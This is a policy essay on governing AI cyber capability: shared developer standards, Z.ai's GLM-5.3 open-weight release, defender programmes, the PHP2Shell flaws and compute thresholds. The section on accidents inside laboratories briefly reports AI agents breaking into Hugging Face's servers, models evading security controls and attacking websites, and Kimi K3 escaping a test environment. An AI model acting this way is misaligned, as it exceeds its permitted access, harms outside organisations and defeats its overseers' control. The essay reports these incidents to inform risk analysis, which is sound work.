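A standard that covers 18 of 20 developers achieves most of what full coverage would, if the two outside it are no more dangerous than the others were before adopting it. It reduces the risk of disaster from 64.2% to 24.7%, and covering all 20 would reduce it to 18.2%. But if the two outsiders each have a 30% chance of causing a disaster, the overall risk is still 59.1% with the standard in place. Even if the other 18 became perfectly safe, the risk would be 51%.

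If the two outsiders were at 30% all along, the standard cut the overall risk by about 21 percentage points, from 80.5% to 59.1%. Comparing 59.1% with 64.2% instead would suggest that the standard achieved almost nothing, but that comparison is right only if the standard itself raised the outsiders' risk from 5% to 30%.

The assumption of independence does not account for users switching developers. When 18 developers tighten their safeguards, some hostile users move to the two that did not, so the outsiders become more likely to contribute to a disaster. Careless customers may move too. In this example, the standard would do more harm than good if it pushed each outsider's risk above about 34%.

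Developers also use many of the same methods and data, and sometimes each other's outputs, so their failures may have a common cause. In the extreme case, all 20 developers fail together or not at all. The chance of at least one disaster is then 5% instead of 64.2%, but any disaster involves all 20. A standard could make such joint failures more likely if every developer relied on the same faulty test.

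### Who the outsiders are

The developers with the weakest safety practices are spread across the United States, China and Europe. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave a failing grade to one company from each (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, respectively) and ranked Mistral last.

xAI and Mistral are subject to US and European law respectively, and according to Özcan and colleagues, Mistral has reportedly committed to the EU's code of practice. A government that wanted to bind them would not need their consent.

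Some developers are outside a rule because its terms don't cover them. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but apparently does not cover open-weight ones. If so, changing the framework might be the first step toward covering more developers.

DeepSeek and Z.ai would be harder for Western governments to reach with a shared standard, because those governments cannot inspect them in China. Z.ai's recent behaviour gives some idea of what might influence such a company.

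### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* reports that Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told staff in a July 2026 memo that genuine security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. Z.ai had followed that approach with GLM-5.2, publishing the weights in June, three days after releasing the model to subscribers. Z.ai published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web.

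Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it finished safety evaluations and strengthened the model's safeguards. It also created a trusted access programme that limited the most sensitive exploit functions to vetted security partners. According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

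Z.ai explained that the model had become more dangerous than it intended. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, so this was not entirely an accident. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concludes that the model's skill at building exploits then grew beyond what its designers had wanted.

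### What the delay achieved

Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, which noze says was three days early, so the delay lasted 11 days. That was only eight days longer than the gap between subscriber access and open weights for GLM-5.2.

The delay gave some defenders a head start. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it released the weights. With the announcement, Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Neither fact shows how many flaws the owners had repaired by 25 August. Eleven days is little time for a volunteer project to repair a serious flaw and get its users to install the fix.

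It is harder to tell whether the delay made the model itself safer. The model card contains detailed capability scores but no safety evaluation results, so outsiders cannot check what Z.ai tested or changed. Other developers soon published copies with weakened refusals. According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), by October Anthropic considered GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk, largely because anyone could download and modify it.

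Z.ai's trusted access for GLM-5.3 became much less effective once it published the weights. When it announced the model, Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used them. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploits, but they can keep that requirement in place indefinitely.

Z.ai did add one lasting condition to GLM-5.3's licence. A company with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.ai before it sells access to the model. But Z.ai decides what the review involves, the threshold exempts nearly every smaller host, and Flash has no such condition. The licence is also unlikely to deter criminals who run the model themselves.

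So the release did little to stop hostile users from getting the model. It did show that an outsider would delay a release for safety reasons without a binding rule requiring it. Z.ai accepted a short delay, which was a much smaller sacrifice than keeping the weights closed, and it is unclear whether it would accept a longer one.

### Pressure on other Chinese developers

Other Chinese companies went further that autumn. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson connect these changes to a proposed Chinese government ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

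The proposal is part of a broader draft that China's commerce and science ministries published on 16 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporting a model's weights would require a licence if the model took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, well below the size threshold, but the top-ten test covers so many kinds of ranking that similar models might still need a licence.

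These rules suggest that Beijing can pressure a Chinese developer into changing its releases quickly, even when the developer is beyond the reach of Washington or Brussels. However, Beijing's aims only partly match those of a safety standard. The draft also protects Chinese companies' intellectual property, and a capability that the state keeps from foreigners may remain available to its own hackers. The draft does not cover weights that are already public, which, ChinaTalk points out, gives companies a reason to publish before it takes effect. Access through hosted services would also remain exempt, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

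Removing dangerous material from training data does not guarantee a harmless model. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data and still produced a model that scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark. A standard would have to test what the finished model can do, even if its developer had filtered the data in good faith.

### A risk framework for open-weight models

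In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Tse and seven colleagues from the two organisations drew on workshops in Paris and Shanghai and on comments from outside researchers. The framework applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier, so it excludes most small developers. It recommends that developers test such models before release and sometimes restrict or suspend the release.

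Z.ai, a publisher of open weights, has endorsed a document that calls for shared practices and standards. Its endorsement is evidence against the objection to a shared standard, which depends on such publishers rejecting common rules. The framework uses the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access.

But a developer can endorse the framework without adopting it. The framework is a set of recommendations, names no company that has adopted it, and contains no promise by Z.ai to follow it. Z.ai's record on the Seoul commitments is a reason for caution. A better test will be whether Z.ai applies the framework to its next strong model and publishes the results, particularly if they give reasons not to release the weights.

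### What a delay is worth

Even if the outsiders never join, a standard that binds only the leading developers can keep hostile users from those developers' best models until an outsider publishes an equivalent. AISI estimates this delay at four to seven months for cyber capability.

The lag would exist without a standard, but it protects people only if hostile users can't rent the leading models in the meantime. If one leader has weak safeguards, hostile users can get the capability from that leader on the day of release. Common rules for the leaders would prevent this, and might also lengthen the lag by making distillation and theft harder.

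The value of a delay depends largely on how quickly defenders work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders use the closed models to repair 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month. Then 96% of the flaws would be left after 11 days, the length of Z.ai's delay, 66% after four months, and 48% after seven months. A delay of a few months can therefore help defenders far more than a brief pause before publication, provided that they have access to the models and act on what they find.

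If nobody uses the time to prepare, a delay only postpones the harm. Suppose a capability adds a 1% annual chance of catastrophe once hostile users have it. A six-month delay then avoids about half a percentage point of risk, but the annual risk afterwards is unchanged. The delay may still be worthwhile if the possible loss is large enough, but it is much less valuable than one that leaves people better protected.

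The delay is worth nothing in some circumstances:

- An outsider reaches the capability at the same time as the leaders, or before them.
- Someone steals a leader's weights, or attackers routinely get past its safeguards.
- Attackers can already do the damage with models that are public.

The first case may be close for some skills. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the leading US models at finding known flaws but well behind them at exploiting flaws. A standard for US developers alone would then delay the spread of the ability to exploit flaws more than the spread of the ability to find them.

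A standard that slowed the leaders' research could also shorten the outsiders' lag. If the leaders pause for three months and the outsiders keep their pace, a four-month lag could shrink to about one month.

### Accidents inside the leading laboratories

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, makes a case for common rules that holds even if no developer outside the frontier laboratories signs up to them. Writing as antirez in reply to an essay by Dario Amodei, he argues that the first serious AI accident is very likely to happen inside one of those laboratories. Their staff use the most powerful models first, while still testing them, and may misjudge what the models can do. Open-weight models are released after testing, and after similarly capable closed models have been available for some time.

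Sanfilippo considers leaks more dangerous than deliberate releases. A closed model is a few terabytes of data, and one person with access and bad intentions could copy it. He concludes that no company should decide alone whether its model is safe enough, and calls for strong common rules and a joint safety organisation that governments recognise.

Incidents in 2026 support part of this argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during internal testing, and Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic also disclosed incidents that summer in which its models evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. None was a catastrophe, but all involved leading developers that had published safety policies.

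Sanfilippo's case against worrying about open weights is weaker. GLM-5.2 came out without a published safety framework, so the public cannot tell how thoroughly Z.ai tested it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, so escapes are not limited to the leading developers' models, though Kimi K3 did not try to breach other companies' websites. Even if the first serious accident happens in a leading laboratory, misuse of published models could cause more harm in total. Sanfilippo also has a stake in open weights. He published a compressed version of GLM-5.3-Flash, which had 27,387 downloads by 2 September, according to noze.

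His main point does not depend on his view of open weights. If four leaders each have a 5% chance of a serious internal accident, reducing each chance to 1% cuts the chance of at least one accident from 18.5% to 3.9%, whatever the outsiders do. A hostile user can switch from Claude to GLM, but that does not get around a laboratory's containment rules. The outsiders would pose the same danger once they trained equally capable systems, so the standard would eventually have to cover them too.

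## Judging how far defence can contain the risk

Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so some security specialists would put more effort into defence than into rules for developers. Srinivas Mukkamala, who heads the security company Securin, told SC Media in July 2026 that AI capability spreads faster than any system of control can track. He wants governments to focus more on the likely targets, by testing power grids, hospitals and government networks as an attacker would and repairing the weak points. If defenders could do this fast enough, common limits on developers might be unnecessary.

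### Adapting to a capability that has already spread

The general case for this approach comes from Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues' *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Harm, in their account, follows a chain of five steps. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Rules for developers act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three:

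- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier, for example by hiding the staff contact details that a fraudster needs.
- Defence makes the use less likely to succeed, for example by training staff to recognise fraudulent emails.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example through spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

In the formula H = N × p × D, avoidance lowers the number of attempts (N), defence lowers the share that succeed (p) and remedy lowers the average damage (D). Because the three factors are multiplied, a 30% fall in each would reduce annual harm (H) by about 66%.

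Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation becomes more important as training gets cheaper, because a rule that covered every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually have to cover small firms and perhaps individuals. But they recommend using adaptation alongside limits on developers, not instead of them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. That is a good reason to spend more on defence, but it doesn't show that defence would be enough.

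### Comparing the attacker's time and costs with the defender's

Defence can contain a threat if defenders can protect targets faster and more cheaply than attackers can reach them. Whether this is possible depends on the field.

One person can write a software fix that everyone else can copy with almost no effort. Owners can also search their own code for flaws before anyone attacks it. But searching is now cheap for attackers too. SC Media reports that the security company Semgrep used GLM-5.2 to find one common type of flaw for about $0.17 each. An attacker needs only one way in. If a system has 20 serious flaws and its owner has an independent 95% chance of fixing each one in time, the chance of fixing them all is 36%. Owners therefore also need protections that limit what an intruder can reach.

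Biology may favour the attacker much more than software does. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei worries that capable models may let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He writes that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. Somebody has to make each vaccine dose and deliver it to a person, whereas a software fix can reach millions of machines in a day.

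If a biological defence takes 24 months, a seven-month lag leaves 17 months of exposure and a four-month lag leaves 20, so holding a model back for a few extra months would make little difference. Developers would have to keep the capability away from hostile users for years, or governments would have to control the materials, which is hard if they are widely available. Amodei presents this as a worry rather than a measured result. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release, partly to find out whether he is right.

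Outside defenders also get no head start when a laboratory loses control of its own agents, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Whether defenders need open weights

Amodei was answering the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. Its list of signatories has since grown to more than 200 and includes OpenAI. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open weights let many more teams find and repair flaws. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Amodei agrees that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

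Hugging Face's experience supports the signatories. According to CBS News, Claude Opus and Fable blocked the company's attempts at reverse engineering, or taking software apart to work out what it does. Hugging Face could run an open-weight model without asking permission, which matters because a company has little time to ask during a break-in.

Hugging Face needed a capable model that would cooperate, however, and its weights did not have to be public. A closed model with fewer restrictions might have worked if its developer had approved Hugging Face's team in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI had both started programmes of this kind by May 2026. With open weights, nobody has to foresee which organisations will need help, but attackers also benefit from not needing approval.

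The letter therefore makes a strong case for giving defenders good models and a weaker one for giving the same models to everybody. Many signatories build or sell services around open models, and Anthropic sells closed ones, so there are commercial interests on both sides.

### A timeline for finding, fixing and installing

Suppose a new closed model lets defenders find the serious flaws in important software in one month. Writing the fixes takes two more months and installing them takes four, so the defenders need seven months. They finish in time if attackers take at least that long to get an equally capable open-weight model, but if attackers get one after four months, some systems remain exposed for another three.

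In general, the exposure lasts

F + R + I − L

months, where F, R and I are the times for finding, repairing and installing, and L is the lag. There is no exposure if the result is zero or less. AISI's estimates of the cyber lag run from four to seven months, so the example covers both ends of the range.

The formula assumes that attackers have to find each flaw themselves, but they can also learn about a flaw from its published fix by comparing the old code with the new. In the example, the fixes come out after three months. Anyone skilled enough to learn from them then has up to four months to attack systems that lack them, even if the lag is seven months. So a longer lag mainly protects defenders while they find and repair flaws. After that, their safety depends on how quickly people install the fixes.

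### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders time with Claude Mythos Preview before similar models spread. The company gave access to 12 large technology companies as launch partners and, according to its announcement, to more than 40 other organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

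Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month or so, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

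Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The figures for 22 May show how much work remained after the scan.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged a possible flaw | 23,019 |
| The model rated it high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
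| Anthropic had reported a high or critical flaw to the project | 530 |
| The project had fixed it | 75 |

Anthropic puts the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks. But 86% of the reported flaws were still open, so that average can cover only the quickest repairs. That count was early, since projects normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic probably missed some unannounced fixes. Still, several maintainers, who look after open-source projects, had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

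Later figures were not much better. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the public ledger almost five months after the launch. Of Anthropic's 26,153 findings, the ledger listed 202 as fixed and another 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed. Claude had rated 92% of the flaws that maintainers assessed as high or critical, but the maintainers gave only 51% of them those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check the ledger.

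The Cloud Security Alliance counted 97 fixes on 22 May. If the total was 202 about three and a half months later, maintainers were fixing about 30 flaws a month and would need nearly six years to clear the 2,096 open reports. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, at which rate the backlog would take a little under two years. Garrity could not reconcile the two totals. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders needed to judge its results.

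Companies that repair their own code are much faster, because they do not have to persuade a volunteer to accept each change. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale.

### OpenAI's wider programme

In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Two weeks later it opened the programme to vetted federal, state and local government offices. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that the company should not be the only one deciding who gets access (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*).

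The programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier for general defensive work and a Red tier for more sensitive work, such as simulated attacks on a client's systems. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), security firms such as CrowdStrike and Accenture can use the models on behalf of their customers but cannot pass on their access. OpenAI has since admitted NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and several national agencies to the programme.

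The best figures on repairs come from Patch the Planet, a project in which OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits help open-source maintainers. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that by 25 October the project had 1,995 findings in 68 software projects. The team had written 679 fixes, and maintainers had accepted 466 of them, equal to 23% of the findings. Glasswing's ledger listed fixes for less than 1% of its findings. The two programmes chose different software and may count findings differently, but Patch the Planet's engineers also write fixes, which leaves maintainers less work.

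Even so, maintainers have good reason to check each fix. Trail of Bits found that more than 130 accepted changes had introduced 21 new faults. None of these broke a security protection, but 16 affected how the software worked.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 71% of websites. In October 2026 its developers published emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in.

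@IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026) reports that a PHP developer noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while working through the results of a security audit. Nobody had found a way to exploit it then, and the possible repairs might have broken existing programs. The developers could not agree on a repair, so the work stalled.

The security company Calif began an AI-assisted audit on 30 July 2026. On 11 August it reported that an old flaw could let attackers take control of a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The security company Wiz found another route on 24 August, and OpenAI found one more on 18 September. The tools included Claude Mythos and Daybreak Red. Three teams found related flaws within six weeks, so defenders can't count on attackers missing such flaws for long.

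The table lists the events of October and November. It draws on the PHP Foundation's account in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) and on two Cybernews reports, *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) and *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record attempted attacks, four days before the fixes |
| 20 October | The flaws' reference numbers leak. PHP's developers bring the release forward by a day. Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack |
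| 21 October | The security company Chainguard releases fixed software more than six hours early. PHP's developers publish the fixes later that day |
| 22–23 October | Owners update about 4.3 million services a day, after which the pace drops sharply |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirms attacks. About 32.5 million services still report a vulnerable version |
| 19 November | More than half of the exposed servers remain vulnerable. PHP's developers prepare another set of critical fixes |

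Many people expected a disaster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider taking systems offline if they could not fix them at once, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took systems offline.

The known damage has been small by comparison. By 26 October, one group of researchers had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses, but SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that there was no public report of a successful one. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* described millions of attempts and a handful of confirmed break-ins. Cybernews later reported that suspected China-linked hackers had breached a network affiliated with the US government,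 and that a security company had found dozens of compromised firewalls.

ITPro's experts attribute this to the difficulty of the attack, which depends on details of each server that an outsider cannot easily discover. Central protection probably helped too. Cloudflare, for example, blocked the known attacks for all its customers, including those on free plans. Fast repair can't be the main reason, because most of the vulnerable servers stayed vulnerable. If the flaw had been easier to exploit, such slow repairs could have been disastrous. The flaw is still dangerous. SC Media reports that Trail of Bits has built a much more reliable attack, which it has not published.

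Early access to closed models helped defenders here. Calif and OpenAI reported the problem two weeks before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, but the fixes came out 57 days after the weights. There is no evidence that anyone used GLM-5.3 to find the flaws, and it may not have been capable of finding them. If it was, the defenders lost their lead long before they fixed the flaws.

### Putting measured times into the timeline

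The PHP case provides real figures for each stage. IPinfo tracked 87,865 websites that were still vulnerable the day after the fix (*Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*).

| Stage | Invented example | PHP flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 1 month | 12 days from the start of Calif's audit |
| Fixing | 2 months | 71 days |
| Installing, where a hosting company does it | 4 months | 96% of sites within 2 days |
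| Installing, where each owner does it | 4 months | 13% of sites after 2 days, 23% after 14 |

Finding and fixing took 83 days, or 2.7 months. Hosting companies that update PHP for their customers therefore finished well within a four-month lag.

Owners of self-managed cloud servers did not. Between the second and the 14th day, the share of their sites still vulnerable fell from 87.5% to 77.3%. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, 90% of the sites would have the fix after about seven months. The whole process would then take almost ten months, three to six months longer than the lag. The real time could be longer, because updates slow once the most attentive owners have finished, or shorter, because some Linux systems install a fix without changing the version number that IPinfo measures.

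Some owners have no easy fix to install. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that about 24 million services were running PHP 8.1 or older, which PHP's developers no longer support. Only about 8.8 million of the vulnerable services could move to a ready-made new version. Installing fixes in a hurry also carries risks. IPinfo notes that fixes stopped some systems from restarting in November, during a several-day outage of the US National Security Agency's internal network.

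The workload is also growing. The US government's database of software flaws added more than 17,000 entries a month in October and November 2026, about four times the 2025 average. Better tools for finding flaws may lead to fixes faster than small organisations can install them, unless installation becomes largely automatic.

### Who pays for defence at small organisations

Organisations often spend too little on security because other people bear much of the loss. Suppose a clinic has a 5% chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $50,000 and its patients $450,000. Preventing the break-in would cost $10,000 a year. The clinic's own expected loss is only $2,500 a year, so it saves money by doing nothing. With the patients' losses included, the expected loss is $25,000 a year, so the protection is worth buying if somebody else contributes.

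Open-source software has a similar problem, because millions of users depend on work that few of them fund. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May that it had won a grant from Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, to pay for a security team. @IT reports that since July, PHP's security team has also had to deal with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI makes such reports easy to write, but maintainers have to spend time checking them.

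AI developers have begun to pay for some of this defence. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, training and support for essential services such as water, electricity and local government. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026) describes a pilot with a US organisation that shares threat information among thousands of public bodies. Exame points out that the subsidy lasts six months and provides access rather than cash. A town with no security staff can't do much with access alone, because someone still has to check the findings and install the fixes.

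The PHP figures suggest that money may achieve more if it is spent on moving small organisations onto services that somebody else maintains. The sites on managed hosting were safe within two days, although their owners did nothing. Moving more organisations would concentrate risk in fewer hosting companies, but those companies can afford security teams.

### Why defenders need developers to hold back together

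Early access gives defenders a head start only until some developer offers the same capability to everyone. Suppose three developers each agree to let defenders use a new capability for six months before general release. If a fourth develops the same capability two months after the first and immediately publishes the model's weights, defenders get a head start of two months, even if the other three wait the full six.

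Something like this happened in 2026. SC Media reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on one test of exploit building after about four months. Within months of OpenAI's own restricted release, other companies had published open-weight models that OpenAI considered only a few months behind the frontier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

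The PHP release shows the problem on a smaller scale. Software distributors received the fixes early and agreed to publish them at the same time. When Chainguard published first, attackers could study the fixes while most users still had nothing to install. The PHP Foundation publicly criticised Chainguard, but the agreement apparently provided no other penalty.

A common rule on staged release would need a minimum period, and the PHP case gives a rough idea of its length. Finding and fixing took 83 days, so about three months of access for defenders would have covered both stages, but Z.ai's 11-day delay with GLM-5.3 would have been far too short. Other flaws may take more or less time. Developers would also have to agree on who counts as a defender. OpenAI's programme is broader than Anthropic's, so it reaches more of the organisations that need help but carries more risk of misuse.

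The companies that promote defence also call for rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on the day of the PHP fixes, describes a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong offensive tools become widely available. In the full plan, OpenAI asks governments to require model developers, businesses that deploy AI, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to give defenders advanced AI and to address old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance.

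Against cyberattacks, a shared standard can preserve the months in which defenders find and fix flaws, but this helps only if owners install the fixes. Relying on defence is much harder to justify in biology, where a defence might take years, and safeguards would have to hold on every sufficiently capable model. Rules on future releases cannot withdraw weights that are already public, such as GLM-5.3's, so people exposed to attacks with that model depend on how quickly somebody repairs their systems.

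## Judging what limits on computing power can do

Everyone who runs GLM-5.3 needs chips, and training a stronger model takes thousands of them. Some policymakers therefore want to limit access to computing power.

### Why compute attracts regulators

Unlike a model's weights, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, every chip has to be manufactured. Nvidia is the main seller of AI chips, and chipmakers depend on tools from a few firms such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A government with authority over these companies can affect much of the world's supply of AI chips.

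Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide, because their owner has to buy them, house them and supply them with electricity. Chen Jing, vice president of a Chinese technology research institute, says in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* that training needs thousands or even tens of thousands of chips working together reliably for months. Compute also gives regulators an early warning, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and nobody can test a model until it exists.

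Governments can control compute in three ways:

- Export controls restrict who can buy chips or the machines that make them.
- Training rules impose duties, such as safety tests, on developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of compute.
- Cloud rules restrict who can rent chips, or require the companies that rent them out to check their customers.

Export controls and training rules mostly affect developers. Cloud rules could also affect someone who only wants to run a published model.

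### How a fixed training threshold ages

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure in China's draft export rules, and the first model of that size has a dangerous ability. Suppose also that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in Anthropic's worked example. In the last column of the table, the leaders are assumed to keep doubling their training compute every six months, roughly the rate since 2010 according to Pilz and colleagues.

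| Years after the first model | Compute needed to match it | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After one year, a newcomer can match the first model with a third of the computing power set as the threshold, so the law doesn't require a test. Regulators could keep up by cutting the threshold to a third of its level every year. After five years it would be about 4 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Pilz and colleagues estimate that this training cost at least $4.6 million, and report that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. A threshold that low would cover many universities and small firms.

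Supporters of thresholds reply that they are meant to catch new frontier models rather than contain older ones. The biggest spenders' training runs stay above the threshold because they keep growing, and governments can test the resulting models to learn what they can do before smaller developers can reproduce it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and want governments to use that time to prepare.

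The reply is sound, but a fixed threshold doesn't fit this purpose perfectly either. If the price of computing keeps halving every two years, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost about $75 million in four years, so more developers would cross the threshold with models far behind the frontier. Regulators would have to raise the threshold over time to cover only the frontier but lower it to contain an old ability, so a single number can't serve both aims. They can still use it as a cheap first filter to decide which models to test.

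### Gains that a training threshold misses

A compute threshold works less well when a model improves without a larger training run. *GLM-5.3* reports that its model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws, GLM-5.2 completed 29 within two hours and GLM-5.3 completed 105. With six hours, they completed 39 and 130.

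A rule that counted only the compute for the base model would treat the two models as identical. Legislators could count post-training as well, but if it adds only a little to the total, a model could become much more dangerous without exceeding the limit. They would do better to require a new test after any substantial post-training.

People can also improve a finished model without training it further. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three ways to do this:

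- Letting the model work for longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- Giving it better tools. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw.
- Combining it with restricted data or equipment. The paper cites research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

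Most of the striking results with tools came from models at or near the frontier, so the base model still limits how much tools can add. Goemans and colleagues accept this, but worry that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability with cheap additions, and that a design for better tools spreads freely once somebody publishes it.

Distillation also helps developers get round limits on training compute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many to pass for ordinary customers. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of the same practice. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*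 (2026) notes that these disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from research into mainstream industry.

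### What it takes to run an open-weight model

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up about 753 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so six of them can hold the parameters.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | H200 chips needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,507 GB | 11 |
| 8 | 753 GB | 6 |
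| 4 | 377 GB | 3 |

Data centres usually install these chips in servers of eight. One server can therefore hold an 8-bit copy of the model and still have about 375 gigabytes for the agents' working memory, which stores what each agent has read and written.

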